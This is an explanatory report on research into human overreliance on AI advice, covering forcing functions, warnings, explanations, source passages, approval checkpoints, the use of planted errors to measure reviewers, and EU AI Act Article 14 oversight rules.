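Much of the current research builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click, wait 30 seconds or make their own choice. Researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think.

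When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who faced an obstacle and 49% for people without AI. The obstacles therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with the obstacles (57%) as without them (56%). The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so these averages imply that the obstacles lowered accuracy on the questions it got right, from about 72% to 67%. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. People found the versions with obstacles more complex but weren't significantly less willing to use them.

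Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may help less when the AI is usually better than the person. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, those who first wrote down their own assessment scored 82%, and physicians using conventional resources scored 75%. Neither the difference in score between the two orders nor the difference in time (631 and 688 seconds per case) was significant. However, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

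In the trial, the physicians who decided first then pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues saw signs that these answers influenced the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should leave their own answer out of the prompt.

Some newer remedies ask people to question the AI's plan. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but they can still approve a faulty one. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, some did both and some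 did neither.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. The abstract therefore overstates the results when it says the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". An adjusted analysis also links that question to less accurate feedback, the opposite of the raw result. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it had the highest over-reliance rate, so a firm shouldn't choose a remedy by asking users which one they like.

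### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of presenting GPT-4o's advice to 400 people. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words in which the model's confidence was low, and the third gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer. Everyone answered each question before seeing the advice, which was right about half the time.

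The table shows results for logic questions from a law school admission test, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

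Deciding first doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong advice. Even those who had already committed to another answer switched to ordinary wrong advice more than half the time. Highlighting made people follow wrong advice less, but it seems to have discouraged them from following right advice almost as much. It marked words the model had assigned a low probability, which aren't necessarily false. Highlighting also made people take longer and rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

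The evidence for the reminder is weak, though it looks like the best remedy because it took almost no time and seemed to improve both kinds of decision. When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, no version significantly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, and only the reminder on the logic questions passed the usual threshold (p = 0.04). One pass in 12 could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

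*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", can make people rely less on a model's answers. This helps only if these phrases appear mainly in answers that are wrong.

A warning about a particular answer gives people a better idea of where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which physicians were given ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice was seriously flawed in three of them. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Three models from different families supplied the ratings. These cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect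 of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights can also mislead, because if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### Explanations, links and source passages

Explanations meant to help people judge an answer often just make it more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them a model's answer, with or without an explanation and links.

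| What people saw | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. People opened a link only about a quarter of the time, but those checks seem to have mattered. When there was no explanation, links added about 30 seconds to the time people spent on wrong answers and 11 seconds on right ones, probably because some people found a conflict and tried to resolve it.

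However, links raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and two-thirds still agreed with a wrong answer that had links. These links all led to real, relevant pages. Li and Aral found that invalid links raise trust as much as valid ones, which suggests that bad links would remove the benefit but still raise confidence.

People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation revealed a contradiction. For example, one wrong answer put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. If a workflow passes on only the conclusion, the people checking it can't see such contradictions.

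Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the filing example. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

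| Support | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 41% | 98% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), but that score is misleading. People with AI explanations accepted nearly every answer, so they scored well on the right answers, which were the majority. They also trusted the AI that had supplied the answers more than the other groups did. The passages cut the time by more than a quarter with no apparent drop in how many wrong answers people caught, although people became somewhat too suspicious of right answers.

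The test was unfair to the explanations because Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that another AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. Although the model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, a model told to look for errors might have helped people much more. The result is a good reason not to present a defense of the output to reviewers as a check.

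Whether the time saved is worth the missed errors depends on the error rate. For every 100 answers, checking with explanations instead of the whole article saved people about 34 minutes, but they caught about 10 fewer of the 30 errors, so they saved about 3.4 minutes for each extra error missed. If only 2% of answers were wrong and the detection rates stayed the same, they would save about 51 minutes for each extra error missed.

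Passages are also limited, because a fact that changes the meaning may be elsewhere in the document. When an answer was a list or summary, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. In the filing example, the manager could see the relevant row beside each extracted figure, with a link to the whole filing for claims that combine several parts of it.

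Experts may get more from explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. They conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify errors. But GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2 points. The difference between the two AI groups was also not statistically significant after adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds.

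Radiologists given a list of possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not significantly more accurate than without AI. The trade article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that this format also made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Bokov and colleagues describe another study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

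### Mandatory checkpoints and training

Requiring a person to approve an AI's work doesn't guarantee that they check it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSLR, a system in which AI agents help researchers review scientific literature. A person has to approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and approve the final report, but they can pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation.

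In October and November 2025, 63 people used the system for about 15 minutes each and then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Of these, 22 (35%) expressed high trust (4 or 5 on a five-point scale), 22 were neutral and 19 expressed low trust. People who expected the system to save more time tended to trust unchecked output more.

These answers describe an attitude, and nobody recorded whether the 22 skipped any checks. Some may have taken "additional" to mean beyond the mandatory checkpoints, in which case a high rating could reflect confidence in the checkpoints. Islam and colleagues also didn't measure the summaries' accuracy, so they can't say whether the trust was misplaced. About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene.

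Islam and colleagues propose making checkpoints more demanding at the stages where an error would do the most damage, such as by requiring the researcher to open a cited source or confirm particular claims against it. They didn't test this, but it fits the evidence on links and passages. A manager who has to enter the page number where the revenue figure appears must at least find a page, while a manager who only has to sign can approve the figure without opening the source.

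There is less evidence that training makes people check better. All the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a course on AI, so the trial can't show whether the course made them better at catching errors.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

A firm can measure its own reviewers by planting errors that it knows about and counting how many they find. Suppose it plants 40 wrong figures in a batch of reports. The reviewer finds 10 of them, along with 5 real errors. The detection rate for planted errors is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If the reviewer also found 25% of the real errors, the batch contained

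5 ÷ 0.25 = 20

real errors, of which 15 escaped.

The calculation assumes that real and planted errors are equally hard to spot. If real errors are only half as likely to be noticed, the reviewer found 12.5% of them and missed 35 of 40. Planted errors are often too easy because people invent obvious ones. It is better to copy the kinds of mistake the workflow has made before, such as a real figure from the wrong row, and to vary their size and location.

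The estimate is also rough. With 10 of 40 found, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%, which puts the number of real errors between about 12 and 35. The range is wider still because finding 5 real errors also depended partly on chance. A firm should therefore combine results from many batches before it judges anyone's work.

Planting many errors at once can distort the result. If those 20 real errors were among 1,000 figures, adding 40 more would raise the error rate from 2% to 6%, and people tend to notice a larger share of errors when errors are common. Planting a few errors in each batch would disturb normal work less. The firm would also need to count how many correct figures the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who flagged everything would find all 40.

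The planted errors must never reach a customer, so the firm needs a list of them and an automatic step that restores the right figures after review, even if the reviewer misses them all. Anthropic's permission study avoided the problem by changing only the displayed command. Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. Showing them what they missed gives them feedback. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, feedback and payment together made people reject more wrong advice.

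### Where should limited review time go?

A reviewer who can't check everything properly can look at every item briefly, check a random sample thoroughly, or concentrate on the items where errors would cost most. Suppose a firm has 1,000 extracted figures and five hours to review them. An error costs $5,000 in any of the 100 headline figures, such as revenue or debt, and $100 in any of the other 900. If 2% of the figures in each group are wrong, the firm can expect 20 errors and a loss of $11,800 without any review.

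A quick look takes 18 seconds and catches 20% of errors. A thorough check, in which the reviewer finds the figure in the filing, takes three minutes and catches 90%.

| Use of the five hours | Errors caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 figures briefly | 4.0 | $2,360 |
| 100 random figures thoroughly | 1.8 | $1,062 |
| The 100 headline figures thoroughly | 1.8 | $9,000 |

Reading everything briefly catches the most errors but avoids only about a quarter as much loss as checking the headline figures. It would have to catch 76% of errors to avoid as much loss. If every error caused the same loss, reading everything briefly would be the best of the three methods, as long as it caught at least 9% of errors.

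Only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate for all 1,000 figures, though it looks like the worst choice. A firm that checked only headline figures wouldn't notice if a new model started getting 10% of the others wrong. A thorough check of a minor figure costs $3 at $60 an hour and saves an average of $1.80, so it isn't worthwhile just for the error it might catch. It can still be worth paying for as information about the error rate. Checking ten random minor figures a week would take half an hour and add up to 520 checks a year.

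The harm an error does also depends on how later steps use it. In the filing example, one wrong revenue figure led to three false statements, so the best time to check it is at a gate before the next step computes the growth rate. A minor figure also belongs in the high-stakes group if a headline figure depends on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

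Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the requirement. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain regulated products, such as elevators. An ordinary workflow for summarizing company filings probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Critics of such rules often argue that naming a human overseer doesn't make the oversight work. Islam and colleagues likewise say that checkpoints can provide "the appearance of oversight without its substance". Experiments support this criticism. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command although they had full authority to reject it, and flawed advice lowered the scores of even those physicians who were trained to question AI output. Awareness of automation bias is therefore a weak safeguard on its own.

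Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organizations using high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch or how much time they must have for each decision. Two employers could each appoint a trained overseer for the same hiring system, and one overseer might catch 15% of its errors while the other catches 80%. A test with planted errors would reveal this difference, which wouldn't appear in the employers' appointment records.
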